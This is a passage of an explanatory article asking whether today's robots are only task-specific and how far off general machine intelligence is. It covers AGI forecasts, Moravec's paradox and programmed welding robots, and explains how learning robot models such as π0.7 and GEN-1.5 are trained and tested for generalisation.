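# Are today's robots only task-specific, and how far off is general machine intelligence?

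## The argument that general machine intelligence is far off

A robot is a machine that acts on the physical world under computer control. Most robots at work today do one job or a small fixed set of jobs, such as welding car bodies, carrying goods around a warehouse or vacuuming a floor. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the common name for a machine about as capable as people across most mental work. Researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about when anyone will build one. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, one of the leading AI companies, expects AGI within three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. The middle answer from a panel of experts and practised forecasters in spring 2026 was 2050, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

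Many sceptics reason from the robots they can see. Robots do only what people built or programmed them to do, and nobody has a theory of how human thinking works, so general machine intelligence must be a long way off. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. Today's robots are task-specific: each does one task or a small fixed set, and fails outside it. (Observation)
2. General intelligence in a machine would require an understanding of human cognition. (Inference)
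3. No such understanding exists. (Observation)
4. General machine intelligence is therefore far off. (Inference)

The claim that today's robots are only task-specific fits what people in the industry report. *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* quotes Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense, who said at the Robotics Summit in Boston in May 2026 that most humanoid robots either run under remote control or have "very specific paths and chores". Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot capabilities in 2026, gives a more mixed picture. Robots already deliver food in several cities and inspect remote sites, but most work that involves handling or assembling objects remains in the laboratory.

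The steps about human cognition have a well-known source in a 2011 essay by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued against the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of superhuman AI by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) breaks the essay into premises, including that the software for human-level AI would have to come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought each route was unlikely to succeed by 2045, partly because of a "complexity break", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. The popular four-step version covers only the first route, so it omits much of the argument needed to support Allen's conclusion.

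In Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, wrote that human-level robots would need "whole new theories" of intelligence and development. He compared computing power to the marble for a cathedral, which is no use without a design and the know-how to build it. An older essay in the magazine Skeptic is blunter: "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it."

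This part of the argument is an inference because it assumes that general machine intelligence would have to resemble human intelligence so closely that engineers would need to understand the human kind first. Eikelboom (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, treats human intelligence as one of many possible forms of general intelligence. If that is right, our ignorance of how human intelligence works is much weaker evidence that general machine intelligence is far off. Engineers also build things they cannot explain. John Black of Brain Corp, which makes floor-cleaning robots, complained at the Boston summit that the newest learned robot controllers are "a black box" even to the people who make them. Black was talking about safety, but his complaint also describes working systems that were built before anyone had a theory of their behaviour.

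Even if every robot in the world is task-specific today, it does not follow that general machine intelligence is far off. A forecaster also needs some estimate of how much work remains and how fast it is going. AI Impacts makes this objection to Allen, arguing that it is hard to tell whether a field will miss a particular date from qualitative claims that progress is slow and the distance long. For example, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan recalls in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that object recognition was one of the standard hard problems until about 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) raised performance dramatically. The main scientific ideas had existed since the 1980s. Someone who judged the distance in 2011 by what vision systems could then do would have been badly wrong about the next two years. However, one sudden advance in vision does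 not show that another is due in robotics.

### Three contrasts that the word "robot" blurs

Some robots are programmed and others learn. People write or record a programmed robot's movements in advance, for one setting, much as engineers write out a washing machine's cycle step by step. A learning robot gets its policy, the rule that turns what it senses into what it does next, from training, much as a phone's speech recognition comes from patterns that a computer extracted from many recordings. In a conversation that AIhub (2026) published, Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said that humanoid robots once required classical control, in which engineers work out the governing equations themselves, and that most modern ones walk with learned controllers. Engineers train these controllers in simulation and then transfer them to the real machine. It is therefore inaccurate to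 say that such a robot does only what somebody programmed it to do.

A robot that works reliably may still do only one thing. *Should robots be generalists or specialists?* (Mason, 2026), a roboticist's contribution to a conference debate, illustrates the difference with a kitchen: the cook can do every job in it, while the dishwasher, the rice cooker and the blender do one each. Mason pictures each robot as a patch on a map of all possible tasks. A specialist covers a small patch, and a generalist covers one as large as a person's. Warehouse robots fall in between. They can reliably pick up thousands of types of object, as Epoch AI notes, but picking is their only task, and they do it in a stable place that people can design around them. In Digi.no's *Fem grunner til at det ikke finnes virkelig intelligente roboter* (2026), Kai Olav Ellefsen, a roboticist at the University of Oslo, repeats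 a half-joking test for a generalist: an intelligent robot is one that manages to make coffee in a hundred different homes.

Learning alone does not make a specialist robot a generalist. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes advanced robots that train on human demonstrations and perform complex tasks they have met before, but are very likely to fail at anything else. Mason expects specialist robots to stay useful even if someone builds a humanoid equal to a person, much as cooks still own dishwashers. Factories buy specialists because they do the job quickly and reliably, and would have the same reason to buy them after a general-purpose robot came on the market. This weakens the sceptic's first step as evidence about the future.

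The difference between physical and mental work matters most when forecasting dates. A chatbot can answer difficult exam questions, but a robot that can empty a dishwasher is still rare enough that Ellefsen was impressed to see one. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, observes that virtually all the visible progress in AI has come in knowledge work, and that the public has no robot equivalent of ChatGPT to try. Forecasts that seem to conflict may therefore be about different things, and could both be right. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argues in Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* that general-purpose humanoids will not enter homes soon, while Hassabis expects human-level cognition within about three years.

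### Moravec's paradox

Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" in checkers or an intelligence test, and "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perceiving things and moving about. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, similarly said in an interview for Web of Stories that in 1961 computers could already solve mathematical problems that only very advanced students can do, yet no robot had the general physical competence of a child of two or three.

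Moravec attributed the pattern to evolution. Animal brains have been evolving to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and in his view it feels hard because humans are still bad at it.

Fung points out in *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* that a robot ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, but that no robot system can reliably do the whole of the laundry. Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, says in Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up* that robots can perform acrobatics that are very difficult for a person, yet picking up a Coke can is very difficult for a robot. Sprinting is physical too, so the tasks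 that are easy for robots are not simply the mental ones. Fung attributes the difference to predictability, because a running track keeps its shape while a shirt changes shape whenever the robot touches it.

Narayanan doubts that the paradox is a law. Nobody has tested it, which would require comparing how hard a fair sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Researchers instead cite the tasks that interest them and pass over the many that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they inevitably look like a paradox. Narayanan concludes that the paradox cannot predict which abilities will come next, and also doubts the evolutionary explanation for it.

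The objection is a good reason not to use the paradox as a forecasting rule. The paradox still suggests a weaker lesson, that difficulty for humans is a poor guide to difficulty for machines, and this is a problem for the sceptical argument. Someone who concludes that a machine which cannot fold a shirt must be nowhere near doing a lawyer's work is using the human scale of difficulty. Moravec himself did not conclude that human-level machines were a remote prospect. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, recalls that in the 1988 book he expected ten-thousand-dollar personal computers to reach humanlike performance in forty years, or around 2028.

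### AGI, HLMI and full automation of labour

Forecasters use "AGI" to mean different things. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of predictions with "AGI 2027" but doesn't define the term, and Lee asks how anyone could score the prediction a year later. Hassabis uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. LEAP, the panel with the 2050 median, uses a more exact definition that covers only non-physical tasks and includes a limit on cost.

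Surveys of AI researchers have mostly used two other terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labour. They told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

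| Term | What machines must do | Does physical work count? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP wording) | Outdo the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks | No | At most five times the human cost |
| HLMI | Accomplish every task better than human workers, unaided | Yes | Lower than the human cost |
| Full automation of labour | Carry out every occupation better than human workers | Yes | Lower than the human cost |

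A system in a data centre that drafted contracts, wrote software, read scans and drew up wiring plans better than leading human experts, but at twice their cost, would meet the LEAP definition of AGI. It could not physically wire a new home, which is one of the tasks that Grace and colleagues asked about. It would therefore fall short of HLMI, which covers every task, and of full automation of labour, which includes electricians' work. Adding robot arms that wired houses at three times an electrician's wage would not change this, because both survey terms require the machine to be cheaper than human workers. The system would fail that requirement on purely mental tasks too, since it costs twice as much as the experts.

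In principle, HLMI and full automation of labour are nearly the same event, since occupations consist of tasks, but respondents put them about seventy years apart. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap, though they suggest that some people may have pictured physical manipulation when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The meaning of the abbreviation HLMI also varies. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) it stands for human-level machine intelligence, which machines reach when they can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

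### What a median forecast means

A careful forecast of AGI spreads probability over future dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of having arrived, with the other 50% covering later arrival or none at all. For their survey, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. When each member of a panel names a single year, "median" can also mean the middle answer.

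A hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 30% by the end of 2032, 50% by the end of 2040 and 80% by the end of 2070. The median is therefore the end of 2040. If the probability is spread evenly between those dates, the chance of arrival during 2040 itself is only 2.5%, compared with about 6% for each year from 2029 to 2032. The most likely single year (the mode) thus comes well before the median. The forecaster also gives a 20% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2070.

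Newspapers have confused the most likely year in a forecast (the mode) with the median. AI Futures' *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects articles in the Guardian, the Independent and elsewhere about *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. The articles compared the group's old mode with newer figures based on medians. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, had a median forecast for AGI of 2028 when the scenario was published, and of December 2030 by January 2026.

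"Far off" has the same ambiguity. It may mean that the median arrival date is decades away, or that arrival within ten years is out of the question. The first does not imply the second. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, but also a 10% chance of arriving by 2027.

The evidence on whether robots are still task-specific comes from experiments on robots that learn and surveys of robots at work. The evidence on whether general intelligence has to wait for an account of the human mind comes from tests of AI systems without bodies and the state of cognitive theory. The evidence on when general intelligence might arrive comes from the record of past forecasts, models that extrapolate from trends or from how often comparable breakthroughs have happened, and surveys of experts.

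## How programmed robots and learning robots work

### Programmed robots

The first industrial robot, Unimate, began operating in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it carried die castings and welded them to car bodies. History of Information's *George Devol Invents Unimate, the First Industrial Robot* traces the design to a patent specification the American inventor George Devol wrote in 1954.

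Devol, in *Programmed article transfer*, describes an arm that unloads cartons from a pallet onto a conveyor belt. An operator begins by taking the arm through the whole job:

1. The operator moves the arm to a starting position above the conveyor. Magnetic sensors that travel with the arm read its position from a row of iron strips, each with its own pattern of notches, and the machine records the pattern as a code in one slot of a magnetic drum.
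2. The operator turns the drum to the next slot, moves the arm over the first carton, and records the new position and the direction of travel.
3. The operator lowers the arm, closes the gripper, lifts the carton, carries it to the conveyor and lets go, filling another slot at each point.
4. The operator does the same for every other carton on the pallet.

To repeat the job, the machine reads a slot on the drum and moves the arm until the code from the iron strips matches the code in that slot. The drum then turns to the next slot. The machine measures the arm's position but not the carton's, so the cartons have to stand in what Devol calls a "predetermined article arrangement". If a forklift driver sets the next pallet down five centimetres to the left, the arm still descends where the carton stood during the recording. The large majority of industrial robots in use still follow scripts,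 according to Epoch AI.

Devol called his robot arm "a more or less general purpose machine". Earlier automatic machines got their movements from cams, specially shaped metal parts that had to be replaced for each new job, whereas Devol's arm needed only a new recording. Each recording could do just one job, so "task-specific" describes the program better than the arm.

A modern welding robot works on the same principle with better components. *Robotic arc welding*, a guide from the British welding research organisation TWI, describes a typical arm that has six joints and a welding torch at the wrist, and can return to a position to within about 0.05 mm. Many installations add a motorised table that turns the workpiece. *The active visual sensing methods for robotic welding* (Wang, 2024) reports that most welding robots in use play back what an operator taught them. The operator inspects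 the seam and picks points along it, then either drives the arm to each one or enters them in a program on a separate computer. RoboDK's *ABB welding templates* shows that in a program for a robot made by ABB, the path consists of commands to start, continue and end the weld, each with named settings for the seam, the weld and the torch's weaving motion.

Factories hold the parts in a fixture, a frame with clamps that puts every part in the same place. The trade magazine The Fabricator advises that the joint must return to within half the diameter of the welding wire, or about 0.6 mm either way for a common wire size. Good modular fixtures repeat to about 0.13 mm, according to another article in the magazine. If a worker clamps a part three centimetres out of place, the arm still returns precisely to its recorded points and lays the weld three centimetres from the joint, an error about fifty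 times the tolerance. EWI's *Arc Welding Robots* (2010), from an American welding institute, warns buyers that robots "cannot see" and that a poor fixture can cancel out the benefit of well-made parts.

Sensors relax this requirement somewhat. With ABB's *SmarTac* add-on, the robot touches the part with its welding wire or gas cup, finds the joint's actual position, and shifts the programmed points to match. Other systems project a laser line just ahead of the torch so a camera can follow the seam as heat bends the metal. However, an engineer has to program each touch search, so the robot can correct only the kinds of displacement that somebody foresaw. The light, heat and spatter of welding also interfere with the sensors, as TWI points out.

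Some jobs vary too much for this approach, but a robot can combine programmed movements with learned ones. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a South Korean production line for electric motors where machines already did everything except insert and solder three power cables. The cables bend, the motors arrive at random angles, and the gap between a cable tip and its hole is only 0.3 to 0.6 mm. The team kept a conventional program for the order of operations and the predictable movements, and added learned controllers for grasping, insertion and soldering. The insertion controller learned from 185 demonstrations, less than 20 minutes of data. The robot then made 108 motors in a little over five hours.

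### How π0.7 learns

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The approach took off in July 2023 with Google's RT-2, an image-capable language model trained to generate robot actions directly (Timothy B. Lee, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, 2026). A more recent example is π0.7, which the company Physical Intelligence released in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026).

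The robot data consist of sequences of observations and actions. An observation contains the images from the robot's cameras and the positions of its joints at one moment. An action is a command to move the joints, or the gripper at the end of the arm, to a new position. Many sequences come from people steering robots by remote control, in laboratories and in homes. Others come from earlier models' attempts, including failures. Ai and colleagues also used first-person videos of people doing tasks, and images and text from the web.

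From these sequences the model learns to predict what the robot did next. It predicts a chunk of 50 actions at a time, which on most of the company's robots is one second of movement. In symbols, training looks for

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t)\right]$$

Here θ is the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters), and 𝒟 is the dataset. The recorded chunk of actions is *a*, the recent observations are *o*, and *C* is the context, meaning the instruction and any other information in the prompt. The policy π gives the probability of the chunk, given the observations and the context. Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the average logarithm of that probability.

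The logarithm heavily penalises a model for giving the recorded chunk a low probability. A probability of 0.5 would score about −0.7, and 0.01 would score about −4.6. The real calculation uses probability densities, because movements vary continuously, and it maximises an approximation to this score.

The formula rewards the model for matching the recordings, whether they show good or bad work. It does not measure whether the fridge door opened. This is why quality labels matter so much in the design of π0.7.

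π0.7 has about five billion parameters, in two main parts. The backbone, with four billion, processes the images and text. It started as Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on pictures and language, so π0.7 did not have to learn what a fridge looks like from robot data alone. The "action expert", with 860 million, uses the backbone's internal results to generate the movements. During training, the backbone learns by predicting the same actions as discrete symbols, much as a language model predicts words. The action expert's errors do not alter the backbone. Ai and colleagues use this arrangement because it makes the backbone's training more stable.

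The action expert generates movements by flow matching, which turns random numbers into a usable chunk in small steps. In training, the computer mixes a recorded chunk with random numbers, and the network learns which direction leads from the mixture back towards the recording. When the robot is running, the network starts from random numbers alone and follows the directions it has learned. This is useful when a task has more than one good solution. If a bottle stands in front of the fridge, for example, half the demonstrators might reach around it on the left and half on the right. A network that predicted the average movement would knock the bottle over. With flow matching, the random starting point determines which of the two routes the robot takes.

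### Subtasks, pictures and quality labels

Earlier models in the series received only a short description of the task. The prompt for π0.7 can contain much more:

| Part of the prompt | Example | Source in training | Source when the robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | "clean the kitchen" | Human annotation | The user |
| Subtask | "open the fridge door" | Human annotation | A high-level policy or a person |
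| Subgoal images | The fridge with its door open | Later frames of the recording, or generated images | An image-generating model |
| Speed | 2,000 steps | Length of the recording | A fast setting for that task |
| Quality | 5 out of 5 | Human score | Always 5 |
| Mistake | False | Human label | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint | Type of action in the data | Choice of the people running it |

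The subgoal images show how the scene should look a few seconds later, including details that words leave out. For example, Ai and colleagues observe that "open the fridge door" does not specify how the arm should grasp the handle.

The labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from clumsy recordings without copying them. A slow attempt in which the robot dropped a shirt goes into the training data with a low score and a mistake label, so the model learns to associate those movements with those labels. When the robot is running, the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes. To test this, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry-folding data by quality and speed and trained eight models, one with labels and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data, and all of it. Performance kept improving with labels as the dataset grew, but adding the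 worse data could lower performance without them. This is good evidence that labels make poor data useful, although it comes from a single task.

Training also leaves out parts of the prompt at random, so the model learns to work with whatever parts are available. Subgoal images, for instance, appear in only a quarter of the examples.

### "Open the fridge door"

Suppose a person asks a robot with π0.7 to clean the kitchen. The system works as follows:

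1. The high-level policy, a separate model with the same architecture, takes in the camera images, the task and the list of earlier subtasks. It outputs the next subtask, "open the fridge door".
2. An image-generating model with 14 billion parameters takes the current camera images and the subtask, and produces pictures of the scene with the door open. This takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end AI chips.
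3. π0.7 takes in the current images, frames from the previous few seconds, the joint positions, the subgoal pictures and the text of the prompt.
4. The action expert starts with random numbers for 50 actions and refines them in five rounds. Running the whole model takes between 38 and 127 milliseconds, depending on how many images it has to process.
5. A simple conventional controller drives the motors towards each target position in turn.
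6. After 15 or 25 of the 50 actions, the robot switches to a new chunk. At 50 actions a second, that is every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

The system replaces the subgoal pictures every four seconds, or sooner if the subtask changes. The robot does not stop while this happens, because the slower models run in parallel and π0.7 uses their most recent output. π0.7 also starts computing the next chunk before the current one runs out. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training to prepare the model for the resulting lag.

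This loop distinguishes a learned policy from Devol's drum. If someone moves the fridge five centimetres, the handle appears in a different part of the camera images, and the policy can adjust its next chunk without anyone rewriting a program. If the gripper slips off the handle, the next images show a closed door, and the policy continues from there. The loop lets the robot correct itself, but it won't always succeed. π0.7 sometimes fails even on tasks from its training data, and it fails more often on new ones. If the handle never moved, a programmed arm would be more dependable.

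A person can also stand in for the high-level policy and talk the robot through a new task, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's shorter account of the model, engineers can then use these spoken steps, rather than new recordings of arm movements, to train the high-level policy so that the robot can attempt the task without a coach.

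### Training on physical experience

π0.7 starts from a model that learned from pictures and text. The company Generalist AI puts the emphasis on physical data instead, and describes its models as "trained from the ground up on physical experience". Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports a dataset of 270,000 hours of people and machines handling real objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces. That is about 31 years of continuous activity, and the company was adding more than 10,000 hours a week. Dyna Robotics (2026) has taken yet another route, with over a million hours of first-person video of people.

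GEN-0 also learns by predicting the next action. Generalist AI measured the squared difference between the predicted and recorded actions and found that, after further training on a particular set of tasks, the error fell along a regular curve:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

*L* is the error, *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in the original training, and *D_c* and α are constants the researchers fit to their results. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would cut the error by about 7%, and halving the error would require about a thousand times as much data. Model size also mattered, as models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion continued to improve with more data.

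The curve helps a company decide how much data to buy, but it describes prediction error, and a robot can predict most movements well and still drop the cup at the end. Generalist AI therefore also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more of the original training led to higher success rates. The best results still required over 550 hours of task-specific data.

### Learning from one demonstration

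Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds. This is in-context learning, which first became well known in language models. For example, if a user tells a language model who wrote *Romeo and Juliet* in a question-and-answer format and then asks who wrote *War and Peace*, the model continues the pattern and names Tolstoy. Its parameters don't change, because the example is part of the input.

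GEN-1.5 does something similar with movement. The model has a memory, or context window, of 30 seconds. A person performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers that record images and motion, then places the recording in the window. The rest of the window holds the robot's current sensor readings. The model uses both to generate 100 actions a second. Because its parameters do not change, the robot can use the demonstration only while the recording is in the window.

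Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the model's parameters. Generalist AI fine-tuned GEN-1.5 on about 50 demonstrations of a task, or five minutes of data. This took ten rounds of adjustment, while earlier robot models could need tens of thousands. The parameters changed by less than 0.15%, which the company takes as a sign that fine-tuning rearranges knowledge the model already has. On ten short, simple tasks, fine-tuning achieved an average success rate of 83%, compared with 59% from a single demonstration.

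Devol's operator also taught the Unimate with one demonstration, and Generalist AI traces the idea back to the 1954 patent. The Unimate stored positions on a drum and returned its arm to them, whereas GEN-1.5 uses the demonstration as a guide to what the person wants done and generates new movements for the scene in front of it. In one trial, the researchers gave the model two separate recordings at once, one of unzipping a pencil pouch and one of taking money out of it. The robot did one and then the other, and in between it repositioned and regrasped the pouch in ways that neither recording contained.

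Generalist AI did not train the model specifically to learn this way and is unsure why it can. One possible explanation it suggests is that physical work is repetitive, so a model that learns to predict the next movement also learns to spot and continue patterns.

### What people still supply

People design a robot's body, which limits what any policy can do. Every robot arm that Ai and colleagues used had a simple two-fingered gripper. People also decide where the cameras go, how many commands the robot carries out each second, and how the low-level controller turns a target position into motor power.

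Most of the data also depend on human work. Even when π0.7 learns from the attempts of earlier models, people have scored those attempts and marked the mistakes. Customers who adapt Physical Intelligence's models to their own robots have to do similar work. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) describes the routine: collect demonstrations, fine-tune the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. Its partners ran into failures such as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this cycle to get a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges of spacers, small parts that go into the robot itself.

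Finally, people choose the tasks and decide what counts as success. In the tests of π0.7, the researchers counted a cardboard box as a success if the robot folded it correctly without major damage. The high-level policy can break "clean the kitchen" into steps, but a person has to give it that task. The sceptic is right that people determine what these robots are for, even though nobody programmed the movement that opens the fridge door.

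## Experiments on whether learning robots generalise

If today's robots are task-specific, a learning robot should fail as soon as it leaves the tasks in its training data. Researchers check this by changing the room, the wording of the instruction, the robot's body or the task itself between training and testing. They call it generalisation, or transfer, when the robot succeeds after such a change. An attempt is zero-shot if the model had no training example of that task. Some changes are much harder than others. A new kitchen still has a fridge with a handle, but a new task may need a movement the robot has never made.

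### One model against many specialists

A general robot is of little use if it does every job badly. Ai and colleagues first compared π0.7 with specialists on jobs that were in π0.7's training data. The specialists were earlier models that engineers had trained further on one job each. Those for folding laundry, making espresso and building cardboard boxes had also been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from rewards for success. Without extra training for any of these jobs, π0.7 had similar success rates to the specialists, and it finished more laundry and more boxes per hour. It also came close to a second set of specialists on jobs such as slicing a courgette, turning a shirt the right way out and changing a bin bag.

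However, π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of the specialist models. Ai and colleagues trained another version without any recordings of earlier models' attempts, and it did worse on the laundry, espresso and box tasks. One model can evidently learn the skills of several specialists, but here engineers had to train the specialists first.

### Unfamiliar rooms and unusual instructions

Ai and colleagues next tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. In 14 scenarios, a person gave the robot a sequence of three to six instructions, which included tidying objects, using the furniture and wiping up spills. The researchers measured the percentage of instructions that the robot followed correctly. π0.7 scored well, and far better than the company's two previous models, π0.5 and π0.6.

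This way of scoring is lenient, because someone who wants a tidy kitchen needs the robot to complete the whole sequence. If a robot followed each instruction correctly 90% of the time, and a mistake at one step did not affect the others, it would complete a six-step sequence only 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53).

The team also varied the wording of the requests. All three models handled plain requests such as "pick up the spoon" well. π0.7 did much better than the older two on indirect requests, such as those for the object a person would use to eat soup or the fruit on the largest plate. Generated subgoal images improved its performance further.

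A robot can appear to follow instructions while ignoring them if the right task is obvious from the scene. Ai and colleagues checked for this with two further tests that reversed what robots did in the training data. Robots clearing a table in that data put the rubbish in the bin and the dishes in a tub, so the first test set out 12 objects and told the robot to put the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. The second told it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, when they had only collected recordings of food being moved from the fridge to the microwave. The older models struggled with both tests. π0.7 did significantly better, although it depended on the subgoal images in the microwave test. These results are better evidence of generalisation than tidying another kitchen would be, because a robot that repeated its training would do the opposite of what it was told.

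### Folding a shirt with different arms

Physical Intelligence collected most of its folding data with a small, light robot with two arms. It had collected none with its UR5e system, a pair of long, heavy industrial arms that stand at the sides of a table and are awkward to steer by remote control. Ai and colleagues ran π0.7 on the UR5e arms and gave it a T-shirt laid flat on the table.

For comparison, they asked ten of their most experienced remote operators to do the same job with the same arms. The operators had steered robots for an average of 375 hours, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. Each made three attempts, with no warm-up.

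| | Success rate | Average task progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with subgoal images | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten human operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

Task progress gives partial credit for each fold and for the neatness of the result. On that measure the people were somewhat ahead.

π0.7 also used a different technique from the human operators. When recording the training data on the small robot, they usually tilted the gripper and pressed the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically onto the cloth, which suits the longer arms better. The company had never recorded anyone folding a shirt with those arms, so π0.7 could not have copied the technique from such a recording.

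This result does not show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person. The operators were controlling unfamiliar machinery remotely, and most of them could presumably have folded the shirt by hand without a failure. They would probably also have improved with an afternoon's practice. With only 30 attempts and a success rate near 80%, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a true difference of ten points. The model had also trained on recordings of these arms doing other jobs, so only the combination of arms and task was new.

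How much a robot's body matters depends on the task. The older models transferred well to another robot when the task was setting a table and the data came from several kinds of robot. The gap in performance between models widened as the robots became less alike. In one test, the training data showed a small two-armed robot putting shirts into a paper bag, with one arm holding the bag open. A much larger robot with a single arm had to do the same task. π0.7 made the arm reach in from above, and clearly outperformed both earlier models.

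### New tasks, with and without a coach

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and between 60% and 80% of the time on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot. The lower success rate would be unacceptable in a factory, but a strictly task-specific machine should fail outright in these unseen cases.

Several of the new tasks were short. The robot pressed the plunger of a French press, scooped rice into a cooker, wiped a pair of headphones with a cloth and spun a desk fan. The company had not collected data for any of these tasks, and π0.7 did them from instructions alone.

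The robot needed help with longer tasks. When the researchers only told it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed just part of the job, as Ai and colleagues acknowledge in their shorter account. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. Coaching also made it much better at toasting a bagel, which involved opening a toaster oven, turning its knob and fetching a plate from an overhead cupboard. The older models could not follow the coaching well enough to make much progress.

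On five tasks, the robot performed about as well alone as with a live coach after the engineers trained its high-level policy on the spoken instructions from several coached attempts. For tasks of this length, π0.7 generalised in its movements but still needed a person to supply the plan, at least the first few times.

Ai and colleagues also tested whether the model's ability to do unseen tasks depends on the variety of its training data. They removed the 20% of their robot data that covered the greatest variety of tasks, trained a new version of the model on the rest, and tested it on some of the short unseen tasks. For comparison, they trained another version without a random 20%, so that both had the same amount of data. The version without the varied data did much worse than both the other version and the full model. Of all the company's experiments, this one is the most informative about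 the future, because it suggests that robots become more general as companies record more kinds of task, not merely more hours of the same ones.

### Learning from a single demonstration

On ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded 59% of the time after one demonstration and 83% after fine-tuning. Generalist AI says that skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those learned from fine-tuning. In the most extreme version of fine-tuning, the company adjusted the model's parameters only once, using one minute of recordings, and measured 66.5% success on a task the model had not trained on before.

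The company compares these results with GPT-3, the language model that made learning from a few examples famous in 2020. GPT-3 averaged roughly 45% on a broad set of language tasks after one example, and up to about 65% after a hundred or so. Language models improved quickly after GPT-3, which is some reason to think robots might too. But the scores can't be used to judge whether the robot tasks are harder than the language tasks, because there is no common scale for answering a question and opening a jar.

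Some of the most striking behaviour was reported without a success rate. Generalist AI fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people using a brush to sweep a block into a bowl. When the researchers gave the robot a banana instead, it swept with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl, which no one had demonstrated. The company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million scenes in its training data and found nothing that closely resembled this. The episode is good evidence that such improvisation can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

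Academic results with other models are less encouraging. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2026) found that pretrained robot models failed at many new tasks without further training. After fine-tuning on one demonstration, the robot attempted the right task, but in some cases it still succeeded less than 5% of the time. The team then let the robot practise by itself, with a reward for finishing the task. On a real two-armed robot, the success rate improved after about six hours of practice.

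The practice made the robot more reliable when objects were in slightly different places, and it could still mostly cope with new wording and changes in appearance. It still had difficulty when it needed to handle the object in a new way. Kowshik and colleagues also observe that most available models do not improve consistently from one or two demonstrations. GEN-1.5 may be an exception, or its ten tasks may have been easier. The two groups used different models and tasks, so we cannot tell which from their results.

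### Tests that change one thing at a time

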